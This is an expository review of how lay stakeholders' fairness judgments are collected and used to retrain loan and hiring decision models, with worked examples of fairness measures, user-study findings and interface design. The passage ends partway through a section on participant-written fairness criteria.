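# Retraining Decision Models on Lay People's Judgments of Fairness

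## Automated decisions, fairness measures and the reasons for asking lay people

Banks, employers and public agencies use decision models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a service. One way to correct these decisions is to retrain the model on lay people's judgments of fairness. Researchers show people some of the model's decisions, or the information behind them, ask what is unfair, and use the answers to produce a new version. The people they ask are lay stakeholders, who have no training in artificial intelligence (AI) but are affected by an automated decision or have an interest in it. People the system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants, are decision subjects. Fairness feedback is any judgment a person gives about the fairness of a decision, a piece of information, a rule or a whole model.

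### How a decision model learns, and what retraining changes

A lender that wants to automate its decisions starts with a table of past cases. Each row describes one borrower by features such as income, age or years in the current job, and the last column records how the loan turned out. A training program searches for model settings that make the predictions match that column as often as possible. The trained model then produces a score for each new applicant, and the lender accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold. Developers keep some past cases out of training and use these held-out data only for testing, because a model can fit its training cases well and still predict badly for other people.

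Retraining means running the search again after changing the cases, the settings, or the conditions that the result has to meet. If someone judges a refusal unfair, a developer can change the outcome recorded for that case, which is called relabelling, and train the model again. The new model will then tend to treat other people with similar features differently too. This makes the method powerful but also risky, because one correction can alter decisions about people whose cases nobody reviewed.

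Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Learning Fair Representations* that systems that learn from historical data inherit its biases. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, so the records partly measure policing. Deleting the protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or age that anti-discrimination law covers, does not solve the problem because a model can often reconstruct it from other features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) refer to this as "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

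### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of fairness in automated decisions. Outcome fairness concerns who gets what. Procedural fairness concerns how the system reaches a decision, in particular which features it uses. Interactional fairness concerns whether people understand the information the system gives them and feel respected.

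Fair outcomes and fair procedures can conflict. A bank that removes gender from its data has changed its procedure, but women's acceptance rate may not change. Hardt and colleagues instead equalise error rates by giving each group its own score threshold. This corrects the outcome but makes the protected attribute part of the procedure, so a person who objects to any use of gender in lending will object to the correction. Most existing fairness measures assess outcomes. Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 proposed measures of outcome fairness, more than 20 of them widely used, while standard measures of procedural fairness remain scarce.

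### The group measures on one example

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In the table, we assume that we know who would repay. A real lender finds this out only for the people it lends to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Accepted | 60 | 42 |
| Accepted and would repay | 45 | 32 |
| Accepted and would not repay | 15 | 10 |
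| Acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| True positive rate (share of repayers accepted) | 45/50 = 0.90 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (share of non-repayers accepted) | 15/50 = 0.30 | 10/60 = 0.17 |

Write Ŷ = 1 when the model accepts a person, Y = 1 when the person would repay, and G for the group. Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates, whoever would repay. The demographic parity ratio expresses how close a model comes:

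Demographic parity ratio = lowest P(Ŷ = 1 | G) ÷ highest P(Ŷ = 1 | G) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

A ratio of 1 means the two groups' rates are equal. Some papers call the ratio disparate impact. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which describes an open-source toolkit from IBM, divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's, so its version can exceed 1. Many studies treat 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio, and this lender falls below it. This threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal employment law, where a lower ratio is initial evidence of discrimination but does not settle a case. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, warns that the rule is not valid outside that setting.

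Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, looks only at qualified people. Those who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group:

Equal opportunity difference = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B) | = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

Zero is parity. A stricter condition from the same paper, equalised odds, also demands equal false positive rates. The average odds difference puts the two gaps into one number:

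Average odds difference = ½ × (gap in true positive rates + gap in false positive rates) = ½ × (0.10 + 0.13) ≈ 0.12

Zero means parity here too. Bellamy and colleagues keep the signs and subtract the advantaged group's rates from the disadvantaged group's, which would turn the last two results into −0.10 and −0.12. When the signs are kept, two gaps can cancel each other and average to zero, so a reader has to know which version a study reports. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds are still the standard group measures in work such as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

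### Measures that compare individuals

Two people with nearly the same record can receive opposite decisions even when every group total looks right. Consistency, which goes back to Zemel and colleagues, is the degree to which people with similar features receive the same decision. For each of n people, one takes the k others with the most similar features and compares the person's decision with the neighbours' average:

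Consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − average ŷ of the k nearest neighbours of i |

*EARN Fairness* (2024) compares each applicant with five neighbours. A refused applicant (0) with four accepted neighbours (average 0.8) contributes a gap of 0.8. A score of 1 means that everyone receives the same decision as their neighbours. A model that refuses every applicant also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside other measures. It also depends on how someone has defined similarity between applicants.

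Counterfactual fairness asks about one person in two worlds. The decision should stay the same if only the protected attribute were different. Kusner and colleagues define it through a causal model, a set of equations describing which characteristics influence which others:

P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

In this formula, X stands for the person's other features, and Ŷ(g′) is the decision the same person would have received as a member of group g′. Estimating Ŷ(g′) requires a causal model, because changing the group also changes everything that group membership causes. Few developers have a trustworthy one, so researchers often use a simpler test, changing only the protected attribute and counting how often the decision stays the same.

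The simpler test can miss a lot of unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents from car colour because aggressive drivers like red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. A pricing model that uses colour but not race passes the simpler test because it has no race input to change, but it fails the full definition because changing a person's race would have changed the colour of their car, and therefore the price.

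### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender keeps its treatment of group A unchanged and looks for a fairer treatment of group B. Each row below shows a possible result to illustrate the arithmetic, though a given model may not be able to reach it.

| Group B accepted | Of these, would repay | Demographic parity ratio | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference | Share of accepted who repay (group A: 75%) |
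|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (as now) | 32 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 76% |
| 48 | 36 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 54 | 36 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 60 | 36 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 60% |

With 48 acceptances, qualified applicants have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and three in four accepted applicants in each group will repay. Unqualified applicants still get loans more easily in group A. Raising the number to 54 removes that gap but adds six loans that will not be repaid. Equal acceptance rates require another six acceptances. Any of the last three rows is defensible, and the choice between them determines whether the harm falls on the lender, the refused applicants or the people who default.

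The trouble starts with the repayment rates, 50% against 40%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation that ties the quantities together. If p is the share of a group that would repay and PPV the share of accepted people who repay, then

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

For group A this gives 1 × ⅓ × 0.90 = 0.30, as in the first table. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova used this relation to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied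 that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both statements were correct, because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and when these rates differ, an imperfect tool that meets Northpointe's standard must have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They set three conditions: a score must mean the same in each group, the groups must have equal average scores among people who have the predicted property, and they must also have equal average scores among people who lack it. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.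 The theorem covers human decision-makers as well as algorithms. A perfect model can still violate demographic parity, since it would accept 50 people from group A and 40 from group B, a ratio of 0.80. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity, because such a model could hardly be discriminatory.

That argument depends on the repayment records being trustworthy. Fairlearn recommends demographic parity where the data contain known biases, and equal opportunity where the records are useful and wrongly refusing a good applicant does much more harm than wrongly accepting a bad one. Deciding which conditions apply requires judgments about history and harm, in line with Chouldechova's description of fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

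### The case for asking lay stakeholders

AI experts usually choose the protected attributes, the fairness measure and how large a gap is acceptable. According to Luo and colleagues, they tend to prefer popular measures that are easy to implement, sometimes reuse the measure from an earlier evaluation, and report that they find the choice difficult. Nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on a single measure. Training in statistics helps people compute the measures in the table above, but it gives them no special authority to decide which one to use.

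*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) begins with the question of "who gets to define what is fair". The organisation that runs a system has its own interest in the answer. In *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) note that a bank may want its loan system to be impartial while its clients want their personal circumstances taken into account. The people a system makes decisions about live with the results, which gives them a claim to be heard whether or not their views improve any statistic.

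Lay stakeholders may also know things that the measures leave out. Most group measures in use compare a few legally protected groups, but people also judge fairness by features that no discrimination law mentions. Jung and colleagues add that people often cannot state their idea of fairness but can recognise an unfair case. Machine learning exists because many good decision rules are too complex to write down and have to be learned from examples, and Jung and colleagues see no reason why rules of fairness should be simpler.

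Asking lay people about fairness still involves value judgments, because somebody must decide whom to ask, what to show them and whose view prevails when they disagree. Lay people can also hold the same prejudices that biased the historical data. Gibin and colleagues stress the question of power. Participation can mean a consultation to improve the user experience or a say in whether the system is built at all, and a company may advertise the first as the second. Training a model on people's feedback does not necessarily improve its results on the usual fairness measures; in the loan studies, some measures improved and others got worse. The claim that decision subjects deserve a voice rests on the fact that they bear the consequences, but experiments are needed to test whether their feedback makes a model fairer.

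### Two lines of research behind the approach

One line of research comes from interactive machine learning, in which users correct a model in small steps and see it change. Users choose what to correct, whereas in active learning the system selects the examples for a person to label. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) adopted a technique called explanatory debugging. An interface explains how the model reached a prediction, the user corrects what looks wrong, and the system applies the correction and shows its effect. Users should be able to undo a correction, and the explanation should be accurate without overwhelming them. The "bugs" were originally wrong predictions, but Nakao and colleagues applied the technique to decisions that a user considers unfair.

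Someone who corrects a misfiled email knows where it belongs, so the model is plainly right or wrong, but whether a loan refusal is unfair has no answer outside people's judgment. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, accept this and treat stakeholders as "fairness oracles", whose marks the model should learn from. However, a person who marks a refusal as unfair may simply think that the applicant would have repaid.

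Fairness elicitation, the other line, grew out of a gap in the theory of individual fairness. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed in 2012 that similar people should receive similar treatment, with similarity defined separately for each task, but that definition was hard to obtain for years. Some researchers tried to learn it from people's answers. Others asked people about preferred outcomes and looked for the existing measure that best fitted the answers, which still limited people to measures chosen by experts. Jung and colleagues replaced the definition with people's judgments about particular cases. These judgments become pairwise constraints, which require that one person be treated at least as well as another. People say only how two individuals should fare relative to each other, and the algorithm predicts who deserves a favourable decision. This separates fairness from accuracy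 more cleanly than asking people to judge a single refusal does.

### Collecting, integrating, testing

Both lines lead to the same two steps. Researchers first collect feedback, usually by showing people real or realistic cases with the model's decisions and some explanation. They then integrate the feedback into the model. For example, they can turn a refused application marked "unfair" into a relabelled training case, turn a comparison into a constraint, or lower the weight of car ownership when someone complains that the model relies on it too much. A feature's weight is a number meant to express how much the feature counts in the model's decisions. Developers can pool everyone's feedback in one global model or build a personalised model from one person's feedback.

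The last step is to compare the model's accuracy and fairness measures on held-out data before and after retraining. This test relies on the fairness measures even though doubts about them were a reason for asking people. If the demographic parity ratio falls, the feedback may have been prejudiced, or people may have cared about something the ratio leaves out. Relabelling may also have changed decisions about applicants whom nobody judged. A developer cannot tell from the ratio alone which of these happened.

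## Collecting fairness judgments from people without technical training

Before a developer can retrain a model, someone has to decide whom to ask about fairness, what to ask them and how much to explain first. So far, researchers have usually made these choices, which limit what can be concluded from the answers.

### Whom to ask

Decision subjects have the strongest claim to be heard, but most studies recruit people who might one day become decision subjects, which includes nearly everybody. For *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people through social media and university channels. Between them, the participants had ten nationalities and eleven kinds of occupation, but 29 held a university degree and 19 were between 20 and 30 years old. Fourteen had applied for a loan. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*,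 recruited 18 people in a similar way, at least 12 of whom had obtained a loan. Neither study specifically sought people whom a lender had refused, although they know most about how a refusal affects a person.

People tend to rate a system as fairer when it decides in their favour, which can skew judgments from real decision subjects. Luo and colleagues therefore did not tell participants how the model would rate them. This keeps self-interest out of the answers, but it also removes the personal stake that distinguishes decision subjects from other people. In the 2026 study, 13 of the 18 participants tried to imagine what biases other people might face, while five, including an immigrant who reported an earlier rejection, reasoned from their own disadvantages.

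The general public has a different claim to be consulted, because people who will never apply for a benefit still pay for the agency that grants it and have a view on what their society should accept. A study can represent the public only if its sample matches the population, and none of the studies here has such a sample. They usually rely on paid online participants instead. Nakao and colleagues tested their loan prototype on 388 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 345 came from Europe, two thirds were men, and more than half had experience of programming, AI or statistics. The researchers had already excluded 155 others who finished implausibly fast, did not use the interface or left questionnaires incomplete. This kind of recruitment, at £3.50 for half an hour, suits collecting large numbers of simple judgments, but they are the first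 impressions of people with nothing at stake.

Domain staff, such as loan officers, know how decisions work in practice. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, held separate workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from an Italian bank. The officers focused on individual applicants and whether each could afford the loan. One had worked in a small-town branch and valued what staff there knew about customers beyond the data. The data scientists preferred group measures, and one asked how anyone could establish that two people are similar. The officers struggled with technical terms such as "target" and "precision". Loan officers can explain why a bank treats a short credit history as a risk, but they work for the lender and cannot speak for the applicants. Some may have made the decisions that a model learns from.

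### Six forms of question

| Question | What it demands of the person | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Is this decision unfair? | Reading one application and judging its outcome | A case to relabel, with no reason attached |
| How much should each feature count? | Understanding feature weights and imagining their effect on other applicants | New feature weights |
| Does this person deserve treatment at least as good as that one's? | Comparing two records, without knowing how the model works | A pairwise constraint |
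| Which of these two models do you prefer? | Seeing a pattern across many decisions | The existing fairness measure that best fits the choices |
| Which measures should apply to which features, and how large a gap is acceptable? | Understanding several measures and how they conflict | A measure with a limit, as a target or constraint |
| What is your own criterion? | Turning an idea of fairness into something a computer can calculate | A new measure or a rule about features, once someone has put it into code |

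Simple questions produce many answers with little information in each. In 20 minutes with the loan prototype, Nakao and colleagues' online participants marked an average of 27.8 decisions as fair and 6.8 as unfair. The 18 people who wrote their own criteria spent about 95 minutes each, with a researcher present. They produced 47 criteria in total, but each criterion applies to every applicant, while a mark applies to only one.

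Marking a decision as unfair also doesn't show whether the person objects to the refusal itself, to a feature that contributed to it, or to how the model treats a whole group. Letting people adjust feature weights reveals part of their reason, but the adjustments can be ambiguous. In the studies by Taka and colleagues, people moved a separate slider for each feature, so the weights no longer added up to 1 and the researchers had to rescale them. Someone who raised the weight of income therefore lowered the share of every other feature, perhaps without meaning to.

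In fairness elicitation, participants compare two people without having to consider the model at all. Choosing between two models seems almost as easy. Researchers show participants a series of decisions from each model, next to the true outcomes, and work out which fairness measure would explain their preferences. A similar method asks people which outcomes they prefer in a set of scenarios and fits a measure to their answers. Taka and colleagues point out that the last two methods need carefully chosen material, and they doubt that scenarios let people distinguish between many similar measures.

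Luo and colleagues instead asked people to do the expert's job. Participants spent about 20 minutes choosing and ranking the features that mattered for fairness, then about 55 minutes pairing each feature with a measure and a threshold. The researcher explained the threshold as the most unfairness a person would accept, from 0% to 100%. In the last step, which took about ten minutes, participants learned that measures can conflict and could rank their choices again. With preparation and questionnaires, a session lasted nearly two hours.

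This format did not suit four of the 30 participants, who thought of fairness as a question of which features the model should use. Because the study was about outcomes, the researchers excluded them and analysed the other 26. When the 2026 study let people write rules about the use of features, 12 of the 18 did so. A developer who offers only outcome measures will therefore miss people's opinions about features.

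People who write their own criterion have the most freedom but also need the most help. In the 2026 sessions, participants first described fairness in their own words, then saw cards explaining eight existing measures, and finally built a criterion from menus. One participant selected the feature "job", named unskilled workers as the group to protect and chose equal opportunity. Participants could also join measures with "and" or "or", define a new probability, or require one feature to count more than another. When they could not express an idea through the menus, the researchers wrote code for it during the session, so the result depended partly on how well the researchers had understood them. The cards may also have influenced participants, since 15 of the 47 criteria applied one of the eight measures unchanged. Luo and colleagues told participants that the cards were only illustrations,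 and feedback from their pilot suggested the cards did no harm.

### The principles of explanatory debugging

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out the eight principles behind explanatory debugging, four for explanations and four for corrections, and built them into a prototype that sorts messages by topic.

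Explanations should be iterative, so that people learn about the model while working with it. They should be sound, which *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) explains as not describing the model as simpler than it is. They should also be complete, leaving out nothing important. Soundness and completeness both add material, so a designer has to balance them against the fourth principle, which is that explanations should not overwhelm people.

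People should be able to make corrections on the explanation itself, for instance by dragging a bar that shows a weight, and to undo them. The system should change the model to reflect each correction and show the effect in small steps, so that people can see whether the correction did what they wanted.

In a test of the message prototype, the approach raised participants' understanding of the system by 52%. Kulesza and colleagues report that people corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as with a traditional system. A similar gain would be hard to measure in a loan study because there is no set of correct fairness judgments to check people's corrections against.

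### The loan prototype, screen by screen

Nakao and colleagues designed their prototype with 12 people who had applied for a loan: three in the United States, five in the United Kingdom and four in Japan. Each national group met online twice for two hours. At the first meeting they discussed four invented applications. The bank had accepted a safe one and rejected a risky one, but it had also rejected one almost identical to the safe one and accepted another that looked risky. The researchers noted what information people wanted to judge these decisions, built a clickable mock-up, and revised it at the second meeting.

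The model behind the prototype was a logistic regression with 26 features. It multiplies each of an applicant's feature values x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

Confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₆x₂₆))

The model accepts applicants above 0.5. Six screens or panels present this calculation and collect the feedback.

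| Panel | What the user sees or does | What workshop participants had wanted | Principles applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| System overview | Numbers of accepted and rejected applications, and of the user's own fair and unfair marks | Acceptance rates | Iterative |
| How our algorithm works | A plain description of the model, all 26 features, their importance, and acceptance by feature value | Assurance that no hidden feature played a part | Sound, complete |
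| Applications overview | A list of 300 applications with decision and confidence, which the user can sort and filter | How close each decision was | Iterative, sound, not overwhelming |
| Application details | A bar for each feature, and buttons to mark the decision fair or unfair or suggest human review | What helped or hurt the applicant | Iterative, sound, complete |
| Suggest changes | The same bars, which the user can drag to change a weight | A way to correct the importance of a feature | Actionable, partly reversible |
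| Comparison | A chart of similar applications, and two applications side by side | Whether similar people received different decisions | Iterative, sound, complete |

In the details panel, the length and direction of each bar show the feature's weight, w, and the strength of its colour shows w × x, the feature's effect on this applicant. A feature with a large weight can still have little effect on an applicant whose value for it is low. The details and the comparison appear only after the user selects an application, which keeps the opening screen manageable. Participants had also been unsure about the credit score, and one did not know what 921 meant, so the designers added notes on where each value came from.

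A logistic regression is easy to explain accurately because its weights are the model. More complex models need techniques that estimate how much each feature contributed, so users judge these models based on estimates.

The prototype left out two principles, honouring users' corrections and showing their effects, because it did not retrain the model during the session. A user who lowered the weight of nationality never saw what this would do to other applicants. The first study by Taka and colleagues had the same limitation. In their second study, the model retrained after every answer, and the interface showed the model's updated accuracy, demographic parity ratio and average odds difference. To make room, the researchers removed a graph of causal links between features and the chart of similar applications. Only about a quarter of the participants in the first study had clicked on the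 graph, and about a third had looked at similar applications.

### How much people understand

People can answer a tool's questions without understanding what it shows them. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people's understanding of FairAware, a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They invented 10,000 candidates and built biases by age, gender and language fluency into the data, so they could check whether people found those biases. The dashboard shows four measures for each group: two compare suggestion rates, one is consistency, and one is the simpler test of counterfactual fairness. It also combines the measures into an overall fairness score, and users can change how much each one counts.

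The participants were 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers, all recruited through Prolific. They spent about nine minutes on a tutorial and about 17 minutes on three tasks. They took the same nine-question test of understanding before and after the tasks, and six of the questions required a written answer.

In the first task, participants chose a feature and named the most disadvantaged group. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when the answer was "female", so some may have seen the bias without naming it correctly. Median scores on the test of understanding were low, at 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. Time spent on the task predicted who found the disadvantaged group, but test scores did not. The successful participants were also somewhat younger.

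These results are consistent because the dashboard displays a score for every group, and people can find the lowest one without knowing how it is calculated. The same person may fail when asked to choose between two measures or to say how much each should count. For the question forms in the table above, the success rate supports asking people to identify a disadvantaged group with such a tool, but the test scores are a reason not to ask the same people to set measures and thresholds after 15 minutes.

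People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the tool correlated at 0.51 with their previous familiarity with fairness measures, but only at 0.26 with their test scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. HR employees did no better than job seekers, regardless of their years of experience in HR. Neither confidence nor HR experience is therefore a good guide to who understands the tool.

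The participants who wrote their own criteria appear to have understood far more, averaging 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz afterwards. But the quiz had ten multiple-choice questions, and people can recognise or guess an answer they could not have written. Luo and colleagues gave no quiz at the start, so nobody knows how much participants learned from the session. Participants also had a researcher beside them to help for an hour and a half, which may explain much of the difference.

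### Effort and complaints

Researchers usually measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate aspects such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, 66 people had 20 minutes to mark unfair loan decisions and adjust weights. They rated mental demand at 17.2 on average, effort at 17.0 and time pressure at 14.3, apparently on a scale of about 20 points. Physical demand and performance both averaged 7.2, where a low performance rating means people were satisfied with how they did.

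In their comments, 21 participants called the interface complex or confusing, and 17 complained of too much information and too little time. Seven wanted more information, and 11 praised the tool as simple and clear. Time pressure may also have affected the participants' judgments. More than half reported looking through applications and judging by intuition, even though the screen showed two fairness measures.

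Participants who wrote criteria in those sessions reported a lower load than those who marked decisions, although writing a criterion sounds harder. Their scores, out of 21, were 11.9 for mental demand, 10.6 for effort and 7.0 overall. The tasks and the participants differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that help from a researcher and enough time can offset the difficulty of the task. In the FairAware study, which offered no such help, 22 of the 70 participants felt overwhelmed, and job seekers reported this far more often than HR employees. A demanding tool may therefore discourage the people whose views are hardest to obtain in any other way.

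### Reducing the task to a glance

Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, tried to remove nearly all of this effort. Their website shows red and blue dots that represent two groups, without labels, units or numbers, and asks whether the groups look different. Participants believe they are playing a game of "spot the difference". If most of them see a difference, a statistical test checks whether the underlying data, such as men's and women's salaries, differ too. The confirmed cases are meant to train a second model that flags suspicious data.

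In a pilot with students and colleagues, Tupakula and Shamsuddin compared men's and women's salaries in four groups defined by age and experience. The difference was statistically significant in only one group, the older and more experienced employees (p = 0.036). They report that participants often flagged this group too, and they take the match as support for the method. The evidence is weak. With four tests at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant when no real difference exists is almost one in five. They give neither the number of participants nor the share who flagged each picture. The salary averages in one of their tables are also identical, to the last digit, to the prediction errors in another, so at least one table must be wrong.

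Even if the test succeeded, people who do not know that the dots are salaries could say only that two groups look different, not that the difference is unfair. A developer could use their answers to decide where to look first, but not to justify relabelling a case. The pilot's most useful observation for other studies is that people reported a difference more often when asked about differences than when asked about similarity. The pilot did not balance the wordings across participants, so the size of this effect is unknown. A cautious designer would vary the wording and compare the answers.

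### Practical choices

Twenty minutes is too short for judging loan decisions with an unfamiliar tool. Taka and colleagues recommend at least an hour, without time pressure. Verheyden and colleagues prefer several short sessions, because a single long one would add to the mental load, and they advise treating the results of a first session as preliminary. Splitting the hour over two or three days would follow both recommendations, but the study would lose people who do not return.

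A single tutorial at the start does not work well. Some FairAware users clicked through it quickly and turned out to be overconfident, and many later went back to the page that explained the measures. Luo and colleagues played a two- to three-minute video before each task, when people were about to need it. Explanations should also stay available during the task, as in the second loan study, where participants could reopen the tutorial at any time. The order of tasks matters too. Eleven FairAware participants named the page for changing the measures' weights as the least helpful, generally because they had reached it before they understood the overview.

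The task should include questions that test understanding, because people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand. Researchers might ask participants whether the overall score would rise, fall or stay the same if one group received fewer suggestions, and show a brief explanation to those who answer wrongly. Verheyden and colleagues propose giving more influence to people who understand the measures better. This would reduce errors, but it could also silence decision subjects who cannot explain a ratio but know what a refusal did to them. Using the questions to teach people, rather than to weight their judgments, avoids that risk.

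Developers should shuffle the cases for each person. Taka and colleagues showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones and few judged the others. The retraining data then contained repeated cases, some with conflicting labels. Some overlap is useful for measuring disagreement, but developers should plan it when they assign cases.

People also need to be able to change their minds. Participants in the first loan study could revise a mark as often as they liked. In the second, they could undo only their most recent answer, so they could reverse a correction if they disliked its effect on the model. Undoing one answer is not enough for someone who learns during the session. People understand the tool least when they give their first answers, so a better design would ask about a few of those cases again at the end.

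## What lay people judge to be unfair

When lay people can choose which features and measures matter, they choose differently from AI experts and from one another. The most detailed evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, whose 26 participants chose features, measures and thresholds. The model in their sessions used 20 features to sort 200 applicants from a German dataset into "good credit" and "bad credit". Participants could see its predictions next to the recorded credit ratings.

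### Features that people want to protect

Experts who test models on this dataset usually check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants each chose between one and eleven features, with an average of 6.15. Together they chose every one of the 20 features except the loan amount. They chose gender and foreign-worker status most often (21 participants each), followed by age (20). The next most common choices were three features that no discrimination law covers: whether the applicant had registered a telephone (15), the number of dependants (12) and the purpose of the loan (10). Eight of the 26 participants put a feature other than age, gender or foreign-worker status at the top of their list.

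Sixteen participants objected to features they thought had nothing to do with repaying a loan. One called the use of the telephone "nonsense". Twelve objected to judging people by traits they were born with or by social labels, and eight thought a bank should not prejudge personal choices, such as what someone borrows money for.

A developer can use data to settle an objection about relevance. A person who thinks owning a telephone is irrelevant to a loan decision may drop the complaint if applicants with a telephone do repay more often. But someone who objects to judging people by inborn traits will probably still object, however well the trait predicts repayment.

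### Measures and thresholds

For each feature, participants could use any of eight existing measures or describe a custom one. They produced 128 pairs of features and measures.

| Measure | What it requires | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness (simpler test) | The same decision if only this feature were different | 31 |
| Custom criterion | Usually two or more existing measures at once | 28 |
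| Equal opportunity | The same chance for qualified people in each group | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal acceptance rates among people who share another characteristic, such as the same kind of job | 18 |
| Consistency | The same decision for similar applicants | 18 |
| Equalised odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 10 |
| Predictive equality or outcome test | Equal false positive rates, or equal shares of creditworthy people among those accepted | 3 |
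| Demographic parity | Equal acceptance rates | 0 |

The table counts pairs, so a participant who applied one measure to many features has a large influence. Two people produced 14 of the 20 pairs for equal opportunity, and one person produced 8 of the 18 for consistency. About half of the participants chose counterfactual fairness, so its lead is more convincing than the order of the measures below it.

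Twenty participants used different measures for different features, which a developer would miss by asking for a single favourite measure. Several chose counterfactual fairness for age because they wanted age to have no influence. For foreign workers, some preferred equalised odds, which protects applicants with good and bad credit alike. For dependants, three people chose conditional statistical parity, and one explained that a lender who sees many dependants should also look at salary and savings.

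Participants also set strict limits on unfairness. The average threshold was 6% for counterfactual fairness on age, 3.5% for conditional statistical parity on dependants and 3.2% for equalised odds on foreign workers. Experts commonly accept a gap of 10% between groups, or the 20% shortfall that the four-fifths rule allows. Luo and colleagues conclude that lay people expect more fairness than experts do.

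That is probably right, but the percentages do not all measure the same thing. A 6% limit on counterfactual fairness means that changing someone's age may alter at most 6% of decisions, whereas the four-fifths rule applies to a ratio of acceptance rates. Each average also comes from only three to five people, and being strict had no consequences for them. Some participants first asked for perfect fairness, then relaxed the limit when they considered what was feasible.

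Very strict limits are also hard to check. Only 15 of the 200 test applicants were women who had been in their job for more than four years, so one more refusal among them would lower their acceptance rate by almost seven percentage points, about twice the 3.5% limit. A developer who accepts such a limit needs far more test cases, or has to tell participants that there is too little data to check whether the model meets it.

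### Changes of mind during a session

When the researcher invited participants to reconsider their rankings at the end, ten of the 26 changed something. Nine reordered their list, and eight of them moved only one feature, usually within the top three. Seven of the ten said that a feature now seemed less relevant to credit than they had thought.

The tenth participant replaced credit history with age, saying that credit history matters for a loan and age does not. This person may have first listed a feature that the model should use, and later one that applicants need protection from. If so, their understanding of the question changed, but their view of fairness may have stayed the same. A developer should therefore record the reason for a revision as well as the new answer.

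The invitation probably prompted some of the changes, so ten in 26 doesn't measure how often people change their minds unasked. But it suggests that a ranking from the first 20 minutes is provisional.

### Criteria that people write themselves

When 18 other participants built their own criteria, they relied even less on the experts' usual choices. Luo and colleagues classed 32 of the 47 criteria as self-made. Eight of these combined existing measures, six were new measures of outcomes, and 18 were rules about how the model may use features. The other 15 applied an existing measure unchanged, but mostly to unprotected features, with only one for age and one for gender.

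One participant wanted the model to treat women and men alike both as individuals and as groups:

(1/N) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ(female) = ŷᵢ(male)} = 1 ∧ P(Ŷ = 1 | female) = P(Ŷ = 1 | male)

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, N is the number of applicants, and ∧ means "and". The first half requires that changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision, and the second half is demographic parity. A model that ignores gender passes the first half but can still fail the second. To satisfy both, a developer has to keep gender out of the model and change how it uses other features until the acceptance rates match. The participants' thresholds allowed some deviation from such equalities.

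Another participant wrote a rule about feature weights, w:

w(credit history) ≠ 0 ∧ w(savings) ≠ 0 ∧ w(gender) = 0 ∧ w(age) = 0 ∧ w(credit history) > w(f) for every other feature f

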